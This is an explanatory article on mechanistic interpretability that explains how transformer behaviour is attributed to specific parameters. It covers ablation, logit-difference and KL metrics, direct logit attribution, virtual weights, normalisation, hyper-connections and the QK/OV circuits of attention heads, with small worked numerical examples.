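# Attributing transformer behaviour to specific parameters

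## What does it mean to attribute behaviour to parameters?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. Given some text, it computes a score for every word or word fragment that might come next. It computes these scores using its parameters (also called weights), which are numbers set during training that then stay the same for every text. Small research models have tens of millions of parameters and the largest models have trillions. Attributing a behaviour to parameters means finding out which of them are responsible for it, for example when the model completes a fact or chooses the right pronoun. This is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can follow. It differs from input attribution, which traces a behaviour to parts of the prompt, and from training-data attribution, which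 traces it to examples seen in training. Zhang, Han and colleagues argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that all three rely on much the same techniques.

### One prompt from start to finish

After the prompt "the princess lost", a model should rank "her" above "his". This example comes from *Paper Summary*, in which the interpretability company Goodfire explains work on one small model in plain language. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) trained that model for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* so that they could take it apart. It has four layers and about 67 million parameters.

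A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary (50,277 entries in this model). Suppose each of the three words is one token. An embedding matrix holds a row of 768 numbers for every vocabulary entry, and the model looks up the row for each token. These rows are the starting state of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every later layer adds its output.

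Each layer then has two stages. Attention comes first and is the only stage that moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads, six per layer here, and each head has a query, a key, a value and an output matrix. At the position of "lost", a head multiplies the current vector by its query matrix and the vectors at "the", "princess" and "lost" by its key matrix. The dot products of the query with the keys, once scaled, go through a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides by their total, so that they become proportions summing to one. The head then mixes the vectors from those positions in those proportions, after passing them through the value and output matrices. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the result at position $i$ as

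$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $a_{ij}$ the proportion that position $j$ receives. If a head at "lost" gives most of its proportion to "princess", it can copy a trace of femaleness to the position where the model needs it. One of the pathways that Goodfire found for this prompt seems to work in this way.

The second stage is the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer), which processes each position separately. A first matrix expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, a nonlinear function transforms each one, and a second matrix reduces them to 768. The 3,072 outputs of the nonlinear function are the neuron activations. Each neuron has its own column in the first matrix, which acts as a pattern detector, and its own row in the second, which the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to its activation.

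After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector at "lost" into logits, one score per vocabulary entry, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. This prediction uses only the last position's final vector. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last has access to the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. The model also rescales the vector before each stage, which makes it harder to calculate how much each part of the model contributed to the prediction.

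### Parameters and activations

The matrices in this account are parameters. In the 67-million-parameter model, the 24 matrices inside the layers hold about 28 million of them, and the embedding matrix, which is also used as the unembedding matrix, holds nearly all the rest. Everything the model computes from the prompt is an activation, including the vectors in the stream, the neuron values, the head outputs and the logits. The proportions $a_{ij}$ are activations too, although much of the literature calls them "attention weights".

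Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the parameters to a compiled program and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. A parameter only describes how an earlier activation affects a later one, so knowing what the parameter does requires knowing what those two activations stand for.

### Turning a behaviour into a number

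To divide a behaviour such as "the model prefers *her*" among the model's parts, researchers must first express it as a number. They often use the logit difference, here logit("her") − logit("his"), because the logit of "her" alone has an arbitrary baseline. Adding 1 to every logit changes no probability. A logit difference of 2 means "her" is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable as "his". The difference excludes the effect of any part of the model that raises both logits equally, perhaps because a possessive fits the grammar. This is useful for studying gender, but studying why the model expects a possessive at all requires a different measure.

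In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust the logit difference most as a metric, partly because it grows roughly linearly with what each component adds to the residual stream. Probability doesn't, since the same two-logit increase can raise it by 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the starting probability. However, if a model currently favours the wrong answer, almost any damage that flattens its predictions will improve the logit difference.

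When the behaviour is prediction in general, the usual measure is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over a body of text. It ignores how the remaining probability falls on other tokens. KL divergence takes in the whole distribution. If $P$ is the full model's distribution over next tokens and $Q$ is the distribution after some change to the model, then

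$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero only if the two distributions agree exactly. Nobody has to pick a right and a wrong answer, and a change that makes the model better counts as a deviation just as a harmful one does. The price is that KL divergence also registers a good deal of variation that has nothing to do with the behaviour under study.

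The choice of measure can change the findings. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) studied how OpenAI's GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified the attention heads involved, including two that make the correct name less likely. Zhang and Nanda changed the repeated name in 500 such prompts, then restored the original output of one head at a time and looked for unusually large effects. They detected both of the opposing heads when they used logit difference or KL divergence as the measure, but only one when they used probability.

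### Contribution, necessity and sufficiency

Suppose that the logit difference on "the princess lost" is 2 and that a certain head seems to be involved. The head's contribution is how much of the 2 it supplied while everything else was working normally. The head is necessary if the preference for "her" would not survive without it, and sufficient if the head, perhaps with a few other parts, would produce the preference after everything else was removed. People switch between these meanings when they say that a head "does" something, even though the three can give different answers.

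Ablation can help answer the last two questions. It involves removing a component or a weight, or replacing its output with a reference value, and seeing what changes. The reference value might be zero, the component's average output over many texts, or its output on another prompt such as "the prince lost". Zero is the simplest choice, but it has no special meaning in the later layers. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros and random noise can take a model away from the activations it normally produces. The output may then collapse because the input to later layers is unusual, regardless of what the removed part did. Using the prince prompt avoids most of this problem but answers a narrower question, because it removes what is specific to a princess and keeps whatever the two prompts share.

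When components are redundant, one can contribute to a behaviour without being necessary for it. If either of two heads can supply "her" on its own, ablating one of them changes little, and a researcher who ablates heads one at a time may conclude that neither matters. Trained models do contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which later parts of the model made up for about 0.7 of a disabled component's contribution, so ablation would measure a contribution of one logit as about 0.3.

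Parts can also cancel each other out. If one part adds 3 to the logit difference and another subtracts 3, removing either one shifts the result by 3, but removing both leaves it unchanged. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey count both parts as important, because they require the output to stay the same when any combination of the supposedly unused parts is removed. Under a looser test that only removes all the supposedly unused parts at once, the pair would count as irrelevant. The stricter test seems right if the aim is to describe what the network computes, but it makes explanations longer.

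An activation can be sufficient to restore a behaviour even when the weights of the component that produced it are not. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in one layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If we run the model on random words but overwrite that neuron's activation with its value from the real prompt, the model predicts "Prize" again. The activation is sufficient because the head and the two embeddings had already contributed to it on the real prompt. If we instead keep only the neuron's weights, delete the head, and start from the tokens "Nobel Peace", the neuron never reaches that value. To show that certain parameters are sufficient, we have to show that they produce the behaviour from the input onwards,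 without the removed weights or any activations copied from the full model. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely the kept weights reproduce the full model's output.

### How finely to cut

All three questions assume that we have chosen a part of the model. The 67-million-parameter model illustrates the options. The counts below are calculated from its dimensions and exclude the embedding matrix.

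| Grain | How many | Parameters in each |
|---|---|---|
| Attention or MLP layer | 8 | 2.4 million (attention) or 4.7 million (MLP) |
| Attention head | 24 | about 393,000 |
| Neuron | 12,288 | 1,536 |
| Single weight | about 28 million | 1 |
| Direction in parameter space | no fixed number | up to all 28 million |

Attention heads are few enough to test one by one, and they often capture relations between tokens, but a head outputs a whole vector, which may serve several purposes. A neuron outputs a single number, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. This is a symptom of superposition, the packing of more features into a space than it has dimensions. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of units such as heads and neurons, calls polysemanticity a major disadvantage of working with neurons.

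If all of a model's weights are written as one long vector, a direction in parameter space (the last row of the table) is any pattern of simultaneous changes to its entries. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The neurons involved may be spread over several layers, so that no single head, neuron or layer corresponds to the fact. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a single vector in parameter space still does. Changing the weights along this vector should change the output on prompts that require the fact, and deleting the vector should have no effect on other prompts. They could test the idea only on toy models whose mechanisms they already knew.

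Testing at a finer grain also takes more computation. Because parts interact, an exact answer would require running the model once for every combination of ablations. There are about 17 million combinations for 24 heads, and for 12,288 neurons the number has about 3,700 digits, so every practical method approximates the answer.

### Why parameters are harder to credit than activations

An activation is specific to one prompt and one position. To find out where the model handles gender, a researcher can run it on "the princess lost" and "the prince lost", see which activations differ, and copy one of them from one run into the other. This method doesn't work for parameters, because they are identical in both runs. They also include any weights the model needs for French spelling or computer code, even when it is ranking "her" above "his".

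A weight can be present in a network without affecting its output on a given input. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey mention that the current activations may have no component in the direction the weight responds to, or the neuron it feeds may stay at zero. They assume that a typical network leaves some of its machinery unused, or at least less used, on any one input, because otherwise it would have no separable parts to find. The qualification "less used" is needed because their own model uses GELU, a smooth nonlinearity whose output is hardly ever exactly zero. In practice, "unused" therefore means "with too little effect to matter", and researchers have to choose a threshold for that.

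A weight also acts at many positions at once. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, a set of course notes, stress that a head's matrices operate in the same way at every position, and the MLP matrices do too. On a 500-token prompt, the model applies each of these weights 500 times. Setting one to zero changes all 500 uses, and the effect on the prediction may come from what the weight did at "princess", at "lost" or at another token. An experimenter can, however, alter an activation at just one position.

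Then there is the dependence of weights on one another. If a signal passes through a weight of 2 and then a weight of 3, it comes out six times as large, and setting either weight to zero removes all of it. Each is necessary for the whole effect, and there is no obvious way to split the six between them. Inside an attention head the trouble goes further, because the value and output matrices affect the stream only through their product $W_V W_O$. For any rotation $R$,

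$$W_V W_O = (W_V R)(R^{-1} W_O)$$

so one can change practically every entry of both matrices and leave the head's output exactly as it was. A score for one entry of $W_V$ therefore depends partly on an accident of coordinates. Ferrando and colleagues make the same point about linear networks in general, and add that a nonlinear function applied to each number separately, as in the MLP, rules such rotations out. This makes a neuron a better candidate for a meaningful unit than one of the internal dimensions of a head.

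## How do early layers reach the output?

Suppose a head in the second layer copies a trace of femaleness from "princess" to "lost". The unembedding matrix only sees the vector that leaves the fourth layer, but the trace can still be there, because later layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it. The final vector at the last position $n$ is therefore a sum:

$$x_n^{\text{final}} = e_n + \sum_{h} h_n + \sum_{m} m_n$$

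Here $e_n$ is the embedding of the last token, $h_n$ is what each attention head adds at that position, and $m_n$ is what each MLP adds. In the 67-million-parameter model, the sum has 29 terms, one for the embedding, 24 for the heads and 4 for the MLPs. Each MLP term is a sum over 3,072 neurons.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) bases its analysis of small transformers on this sum. Most software joins the results of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiplies them by one large output matrix, which hides each head's contribution to the sum. The paper splits that matrix into one block per head, which gives the same result but with a separate term for each head.

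### Direct logit attribution

The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one column for each vocabulary entry, and a token's logit is the dot product of the final vector with its column. Let $u$ be the column for "her" minus the column for "his". Leaving normalisation aside for now, the logit difference is

$$x_n^{\text{final}} \cdot u = e_n \cdot u + \sum_h h_n \cdot u + \sum_m m_n \cdot u$$

Each term on the right is the direct contribution of one component, and calculating these terms is called direct logit attribution. It takes a single run of the model and leaves no remainder. For example, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports contributions that sum to within 0.05 nats of the model's answer logit.

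We can split the terms further. A neuron's contribution is its activation times the dot product of its output row with $u$. A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so we can work out how much of it came from the position of "princess". This isn't quite the same as how much came from the word, because by the third layer the vector at "princess" may also hold information that earlier heads brought there from "the".

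Adding up the terms in layer order gives the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. Again leaving normalisation aside, the change in this result from just before a layer to just after it is that layer's direct contribution.

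This assumption is often poor, because the remaining layers do add things and may use information in a form that the unembedding matrix can't decode. *MicroLens* (2026) describes two later lenses that try to account for this. The tuned lens learns a separate correction for each layer, and the J-lens uses the average derivative of the top of the model with respect to an earlier layer. Both estimate what later layers usually do with a vector, which may differ from what they do on a particular prompt.

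### Direct and total effects

A component can also affect the output by changing what later components do. In a simple example, the stream holds two numbers and the output score is their sum. The embedding is (1, 0), and an early head adds (0, 2). A later neuron takes the second coordinate, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. It then adds 3 times the result to the first coordinate. Since $\text{ReLU}(2-1) = 1$, the neuron adds (3, 0), so the final vector is (4, 2) and the score is 6.

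| Part | Adds | Direct contribution | Score without it | Cost of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Head | (0, 2) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Neuron | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | (4, 2) | 6 | | 9 |

The direct contributions add up to the score, but the drops in score from removing each component separately add up to 9, because removing the head also turns off the neuron. Without the head, the second coordinate is 0, the neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(-1) = 0$, and the score loses the neuron's 3 as well as the head's own 2. The head therefore has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of 5. The last column counts the neuron's 3 twice, once for the neuron and once for the head that activated it. Removing both together lowers the score by 5, although their separate drops add up to 8.

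We can also measure the direct effect by experiment. If we remove the head but keep the neuron's activation at 1, the final vector is (4, 0) and the score falls by 2. In general, a component's direct effect is the drop in the score when we remove it but keep every later component's output fixed, and its total effect is the drop when we let all the later components recompute.

The total effect can be larger or smaller than the direct effect. If the score used only the first coordinate, the head would have a direct effect of 0 and a total effect of 3, and direct logit attribution would miss it. Backup components make the total effect smaller than the direct one.

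Total effects also depend on what replaces the component. Suppose that on another prompt the head adds (0, 1), and we substitute that value instead of zero. The neuron then computes $\text{ReLU}(0) = 0$ and the score is 2. This replacement changes the head's output by half as much as removing it, but still lowers the score by 4, compared with 5 for removal, because either change is enough to turn the neuron off.

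### Virtual weights

In the example, the head affects the neuron because it writes to the coordinate that the neuron reads. Elhage and colleagues generalise this with virtual weights, which connect two parts of a model through the stream even if many layers lie between them. They are the product of the earlier part's output matrix and the later part's input matrix:

$$W_{\text{virtual}} = W_{\text{out}}^{\text{earlier}}\, W_{\text{in}}^{\text{later}}$$

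For two neurons, the virtual weight is the dot product of the earlier neuron's output row with the later neuron's input column. In the example, the head writes along (0, 1) and the neuron reads along (0, 1), so the virtual weight between them is 1. The virtual weight from the neuron to the score is $(3, 0) \cdot (1, 1) = 3$. If the head had written along (1, 0) instead, its virtual weight to the neuron would be 0, and it could affect the score only directly.

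Virtual weights are computed from the model's parameters and aren't stored separately. The 67-million-parameter model has about 9.4 million of them between the neurons of the first MLP and those of the last, all computed from two matrices of about 2.4 million entries each. A large virtual weight can have little influence. If the head in the example added only (0, 0.5), its virtual weight to the neuron would still be 1, but the neuron would stay at zero.

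The simplest virtual weights are the product of the embedding and unembedding matrices, $W_E W_U$. They give the current token's effect on the prediction of the next one without passing through any layer. Elhage and colleagues found that this product often helps predict word pairs that don't follow from general grammar, such as "Barack" and "Obama". The 67-million-parameter model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which makes the product symmetric. Its direct path therefore adds as much to the score for "Barack" after "Obama" as it does for "Obama" after "Barack", so the layers have to supply the order.

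Links between different positions need an attention head in the middle. The virtual weight from a neuron at "princess" to a later neuron at "lost" is then

$$a_{ij}\; w_{\text{out}}\, W_V W_O\, w_{\text{in}}$$

where $w_{\text{out}}$ is the first neuron's output row, $w_{\text{in}}$ is the second neuron's input column, and $a_{ij}$ is the proportion that the head at "lost" gives to "princess". The matrix product is the same for every prompt, but the proportion isn't. The head's query and key matrices influence the output only through such proportions. They never add a term of their own to the stream, so direct logit attribution gives them no credit.

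### Why single coordinates mean little

We saw that one can rotate the internal dimensions of an attention head without changing its output. The same is true of the whole residual stream. For any rotation $R$, multiply the embedding and every output matrix by $R$, and undo the rotation in every matrix that reads from the stream, including the unembedding. Every virtual weight is unchanged:

$$(W_{\text{out}} R)(R^{-1} W_{\text{in}}) = W_{\text{out}} W_{\text{in}}$$

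The logits also stay the same. In the two-number example, a rotation by 45 degrees would spread the head's output evenly over both coordinates, and the neuron would read from both, but its activation would still be 1. Elhage and colleagues describe this by saying the stream has no privileged basis.

It therefore makes more sense to credit a neuron's entire output row than a single weight in it. A single weight writes to one coordinate of the stream, such as the 400th, and that coordinate depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. The rotation doesn't change the entire row's dot products with other vectors. Neuron activations can't be rotated in this way, so they do have a privileged basis.

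### Networks as collections of paths

The idea of following contributions through a network of this kind is older than the transformer. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied image classifiers whose blocks also add their outputs to a running total. For an input $y_0$ and two blocks $f_1$ and $f_2$, the output is

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)$$

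At each block, a signal can go through or skip past, so a network with $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths from input to output.

Veit and colleagues then deleted blocks from a trained 54-block network. Deleting any single block made little difference to its accuracy, apart from a modest loss for the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. Deleting any layer from a conventional 15-layer network, which has only one path, reduced its accuracy to chance. Even with 10 of the 54 blocks deleted, which leaves about one path in a thousand, the error rate was only around 20%. They also measured the gradient along paths of different lengths and found that nearly all of it came through relatively short ones. The deletion results are another sign of redundancy, but they concern the overall accuracy of image classifiers, and a specific behaviour of a language model could easily depend on one layer.

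When a block is nonlinear, the output is not the sum of what each path would produce by itself, because $f_2(a + b)$ is generally not $f_2(a) + f_2(b)$. If two heads each added 1 to the second coordinate in the earlier example, instead of one head adding 2, together they would raise the neuron's activation to 1. Either one alone would leave it at $\text{ReLU}(1-1) = 0$, so the neuron's contribution to the score can't be attributed to either path alone.

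Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by studying transformers without MLPs. They recorded the attention proportions on a prompt and held them fixed, which makes the rest of the computation linear if we again ignore normalisation. The output is then a sum over paths. A version of the 67-million-parameter model without its MLPs would have $7^4 = 2{,}401$ paths, because a path can go through any of six heads or skip the layer at each of the four layers. In their two-layer model, they found that paths through two heads in a row did little to improve predictions, but they expected such paths to matter more in larger models. The method takes the attention proportions as given, so it can't explain why a head attended where it did.

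### From components to parameters

So far the units have been outputs such as $h_n$ and $m_n$, which are activations. To get to the parameters that produced them, we need to know how the score $S$ responds to a weight matrix $W$ that the model applies at every position. At position $t$ it turns an input $x_t$ into an output $y_t = x_t W$. Let $\delta_t$ be the backward signal, which lists how much $S$ would change per unit of change in each entry of $y_t$. Adding a small $dW$ to the matrix changes $y_t$ by $x_t\, dW$ at every position at once, and the effects on $S$ add up. The gradient is therefore

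$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial W} = \sum_t x_t^{\top} \delta_t$$

The gradient of the weight from input $a$ to output $b$ is the sum, over positions $t$, of entry $a$ of the input $x_t$ times entry $b$ of the backward signal $\delta_t$. In texts that use column vectors, the matrix of these products at each position is $\delta_t x_t^{\top}$. The terms in the sum can have opposite signs, so a weight that raises the logit of "her" through its use at one token and lowers it through its use at another may have a gradient near zero.

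The backward signal at an earlier token is nonzero only if something later carries information from there to the last position, and attention is the only thing that can. Suppose an early layer multiplies some feature by a weight of 4 and writes the result to the stream. The feature is 2 at "princess", 1 at "lost" and 0 at "the", so the layer writes 8, 4 and 0. The score reads the value at "lost" directly. A later head at "lost" gives 0.75 of its attention to "princess" and the rest to "the", and copies what it finds there. The score is

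$$4 + 0.75 \times 8 = 10$$

Direct logit attribution assigns 4 to the early layer and 6 to the head, but setting the early weight to zero would remove all 10. The backward signals are 1 at "lost" and 0.75 at "princess", so the gradient is $1 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 2 = 2.5$. More than half of the gradient comes from "princess", where the layer's output has no direct effect on the prediction.

This calculation assumes that the head's attention proportions don't change. In a real model, the early layer's output at "princess" also helps determine the key there, so changing the weight could make the head attend more or less to "princess". The full gradient includes this effect. No attention comes after the last layer's MLP, so the weights of that MLP affect the prediction only through their use at the last position.

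A weight's gradient measures the effect of a small change to that weight, not how much the weight contributes. The neuron in the two-number example has input weights of 0 and 1. Its input is (1, 2) and the backward signal is 3, so the gradients for these weights are 3 and 6. The first weight contributes nothing because it is zero, yet its gradient is 3. For the second, multiplying the weight by its gradient suggests that removing it would lower the network's output by 6, but the actual drop is 3 because a ReLU stops at zero. Methods that use gradients to approximate the effects of removal can make the same error.

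### Normalisation

Transformers rescale the stream before each layer reads it, and again before the unembedding. One common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root mean square

$$r(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k^2}$$

and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. An older version, layer normalisation, also subtracts the mean and adds a learned constant. As Elhage and colleagues explain, everything except the division is the same for every input, so we can merge it into the neighbouring matrices. The division remains, and it depends on the entire vector.

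For one run of the model, this causes little trouble because the scale $r$ is a known number. Dividing every direct contribution by $r$ gives terms that add up exactly to the real logit difference. But removing a component also changes $r$. In the two-number example, suppose we normalise the final vector (4, 2) but still let the neuron read the raw stream. Then $r = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ and the score is 1.90 instead of 6.

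| Part | Contribution at the original scale | Change in the score when we remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.32 | +0.06 |
| Head | 0.63 | −0.48 |
| Neuron | 0.95 | 0 |

The neuron supplies half of the score, but removing it leaves the score unchanged because the remaining vector, (1, 2), has half the sum and half the root mean square. Removing the embedding raises the score slightly. This example exaggerates the problem because its stream has only two dimensions and three writes, whereas one component among hundreds usually affects the scale much less. The final division also can't change which of two tokens has the higher logit, because it divides both logits by the same positive number.

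Paths through different layers are divided by different scales, and Elhage and colleagues note that there is no simple way to compare their importance. The scale also tends to grow with depth as layer outputs accumulate. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that any one layer's share of the stream therefore shrinks, which matters for the newer designs below.

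### Erasing and amplifying earlier writes

What a layer writes stays in the stream, but a later layer can cancel it by adding the opposite. Suppose we replace the neuron in the two-number example with one that reads the second coordinate and subtracts it. The final vector is then (1, 0). Direct logit attribution gives the head 2 and the new neuron −2, and the terms still add up to the correct score of 1. But removing the head leaves the score at 1, because the neuron then has nothing to cancel. Some of the large contributions in an attribution may therefore come from writes that had no effect on the answer.

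Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of trained models delete information from the residual stream. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they subtract roughly what they detect. Some attention heads attend mostly to the current token and seem to write a negative copy of what they read. They suggest that these parts may free up space in the stream, which is scarce because, by the middle of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They add that the deletion could be conditional, in which case it might be part of the model's behaviour as well as a way to free up space.

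The original neuron instead amplified the head's write, turning a direct effect of 2 into a total effect of 5. Telling these cases apart requires removing the component and rerunning the later layers. A logit lens offers a first check that takes less computation, because an erased write raises the lens reading at one layer and lowers it at a later one. Information can also disappear between the middle of a model and its output. *What do your logits know?* cites experiments in which lens readings contained facts that the model had been instructed not to reveal.

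### Newer designs that change the stream

Everything above assumes that each layer's output enters the stream with a coefficient of exactly 1. Some recent models don't work that way. *Hyper-connections* replace the single stream with several parallel ones, typically four. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, developed a more stable version at the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has since used it in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). If the rows of $X_l$ are the parallel streams at one position, layer $l$ updates them by

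$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, F_l(A_l X_l)$$

$A_l$ combines the streams into one input for the layer $F_l$, $C_l$ distributes the layer's output over the streams, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with one another. The model computes all three partly from the current input. Applying the rule repeatedly over $L$ layers gives

$$X_L = B_{L-1}\cdots B_0\, X_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{L-1} B_{L-1}\cdots B_{i+1}\, C_i\, F_i(A_i X_i)$$

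This is still a sum with one term per layer, but each term is multiplied by every later mixing matrix. Direct logit attribution can still be exact for a single run if we record these matrices and hold them fixed, as we did with the normalisation scale. However, the virtual weight between two layers is no longer fixed, because the connection now includes matrices that vary with the input, even when no attention head lies between the layers.

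Xie and colleagues constrain the mixing, which could otherwise accumulate and amplify a signal by a factor of up to about 3,000 in a 27-billion-parameter model. They require the entries of each $B_l$ to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to 1, so mixing moves a write between streams without changing its total across them. If a model summed its streams before the unembedding, the mixing matrices would drop out of the direct contributions, leaving only the input-dependent factors in $C_i$. The matrices would still affect what the layers in between read, and therefore the indirect effects.

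It isn't clear how far trained models depart from a single stream. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, found that after an early stage the streams often mix very little, and that most of the signal was in one dominant stream. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a four-stream model with 781 million parameters and found more sharing. They set two streams to zero, restored one, and measured how much of the damage this repaired, using KL divergence. For one pair, restoring either stream repaired 75% to 81% of the damage, so each could largely replace the other. For another pair, the figures were 82% and 67%. Peng and colleagues froze the mixing matrices during these tests, so their numbers leave out any change in mixing that the damage would have caused. The model was also weak, answering only 65 of 21,919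 factual prompts well enough to pass their knowledge check.

Attention Residuals, which the Kimi Team introduced in 2026, change the coefficients in another way. As *Depth Memory* (2026) describes the method, the input to layer $l$ is

$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i$$

where $v_0$ is the embedding and the other $v_i$ are the outputs of earlier layers. The weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ come from a softmax, so they are positive and sum to 1, and they differ from token to token. A layer can thus draw heavily on one early output and nearly ignore another. To save memory, models can group layers into blocks and give each block a single weight. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that does this with blocks of eight layers, counting attention and MLP layers separately. Within a block, the plain sum still holds.

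Here too, the sum is exact once we fix the weights for a given run. But each weight depends on the output it multiplies and, through the softmax, on all the other outputs. Changing one early output therefore changes the weight a later layer gives to every other output. Like an attention head's query and key matrices, the learned parameters that set these weights can change the prediction considerably, but the sum has no term for them.

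## What is a transformer circuit?

The idea that a network's weights form circuits comes from research on image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed three claims, which they called speculative: networks contain features, weights connect these features into circuits, and similar circuits form in different models. They described a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, often a single neuron, that responds to something specific, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A circuit consists of a set of features and the weights between them.

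Olah and colleagues' main example was a family of neurons in the classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each at a different angle. An earlier layer contains cruder curve detectors, and a 5×5 grid of weights connects each of these to each of the later ones. When the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid trace the shape of the curve. When they have opposite orientations, the weights are negative. The researchers then set a curve detector's weights by hand to match this description, and got neurons that behaved much like the trained ones. They regard circuits as falsifiable because the description could have failed this test. They also found polysemantic neurons, one of which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons each respond to five different things, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

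Transformers need a different treatment because attention moves information between positions, in proportions that depend on the text. Elhage and colleagues studied attention-only models with zero, one and two layers, typically with 12 heads per layer and a 768-dimensional residual stream, and ignored biases and normalisation. They also call certain products of matrices inside a single head "circuits", which are the best place to start.

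### The QK and OV circuits

An attention head determines where to attend and what to copy from there, and separate matrices control the two. Before the softmax, the attention score between a position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. What the head copies from position $j$, before weighting it by the attention proportion, is $x_j W_{OV}$, with $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$. Only these two products affect the rest of the model, so we can work with them instead of the four separate matrices.

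In the first layer, $x_i$ and $x_j$ are just rows of the embedding matrix $W_E$. (The models of Elhage and colleagues add information about position only when they form queries and keys, so we can leave it out here.) This lets us write both products in terms of vocabulary entries:

$$\text{QK circuit: } W_E W_{QK} W_E^\top \qquad\qquad \text{OV circuit: } W_E W_{OV} W_U$$

The QK and OV tables each have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. In the QK table, the entry in row "lost" and column "princess" measures how strongly a head at "lost" tends to attend to "princess". In the OV table, the entry in row "princess" and column "her" is the amount that "princess" would add to the logit of "her" if it received all of the head's attention.

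With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries. But the head passes everything through vectors of only 64 numbers, so each table has rank at most 64, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same 64 rows. The head therefore can't store an arbitrary response to each pair of tokens, which leads to characteristic mistakes.

### Models with no layers and one layer

A transformer with no layers consists only of the direct path $W_E W_U$, so it can at best learn bigram statistics, meaning how often one token follows another.

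Adding one layer of attention gives a sum of paths. If $t_i$ is a row vector with a 1 for the token at position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, the logits at that position are

$$t_i W_E W_U + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij}\; t_j W_E W_{OV}^h W_U$$

The first term is the bigram path again. Each remaining term passes one earlier token through one head, and the proportion $a^h_{ij}$ comes from that head's QK circuit. Elhage and colleagues call these patterns skip-trigrams because they involve three tokens with a gap after the first, such as "keep … in mind". Here the head at "in" attends to "keep" and raises the logit of "mind".

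The same head might also have learned "keep … at bay". Its QK table can make both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", but the effect of "keep" on the logits comes from a single row of the OV table, whichever token attends to it. The head must therefore also raise the logits for "bay" after "keep … in" and for "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind by reading the weights, although they didn't measure how much these errors worsened the model's predictions.

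Most heads in their one-layer models turned out to be copying, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's logit. The QK circuit restricts this to places where the token could plausibly come next. Some heads specialise in a quirk of tokenization. "Ralph" with a space before it is one token, but without the space it splits into "R" and "alph". Such a head at "R" attends to an earlier " Ralph" and predicts "alph".

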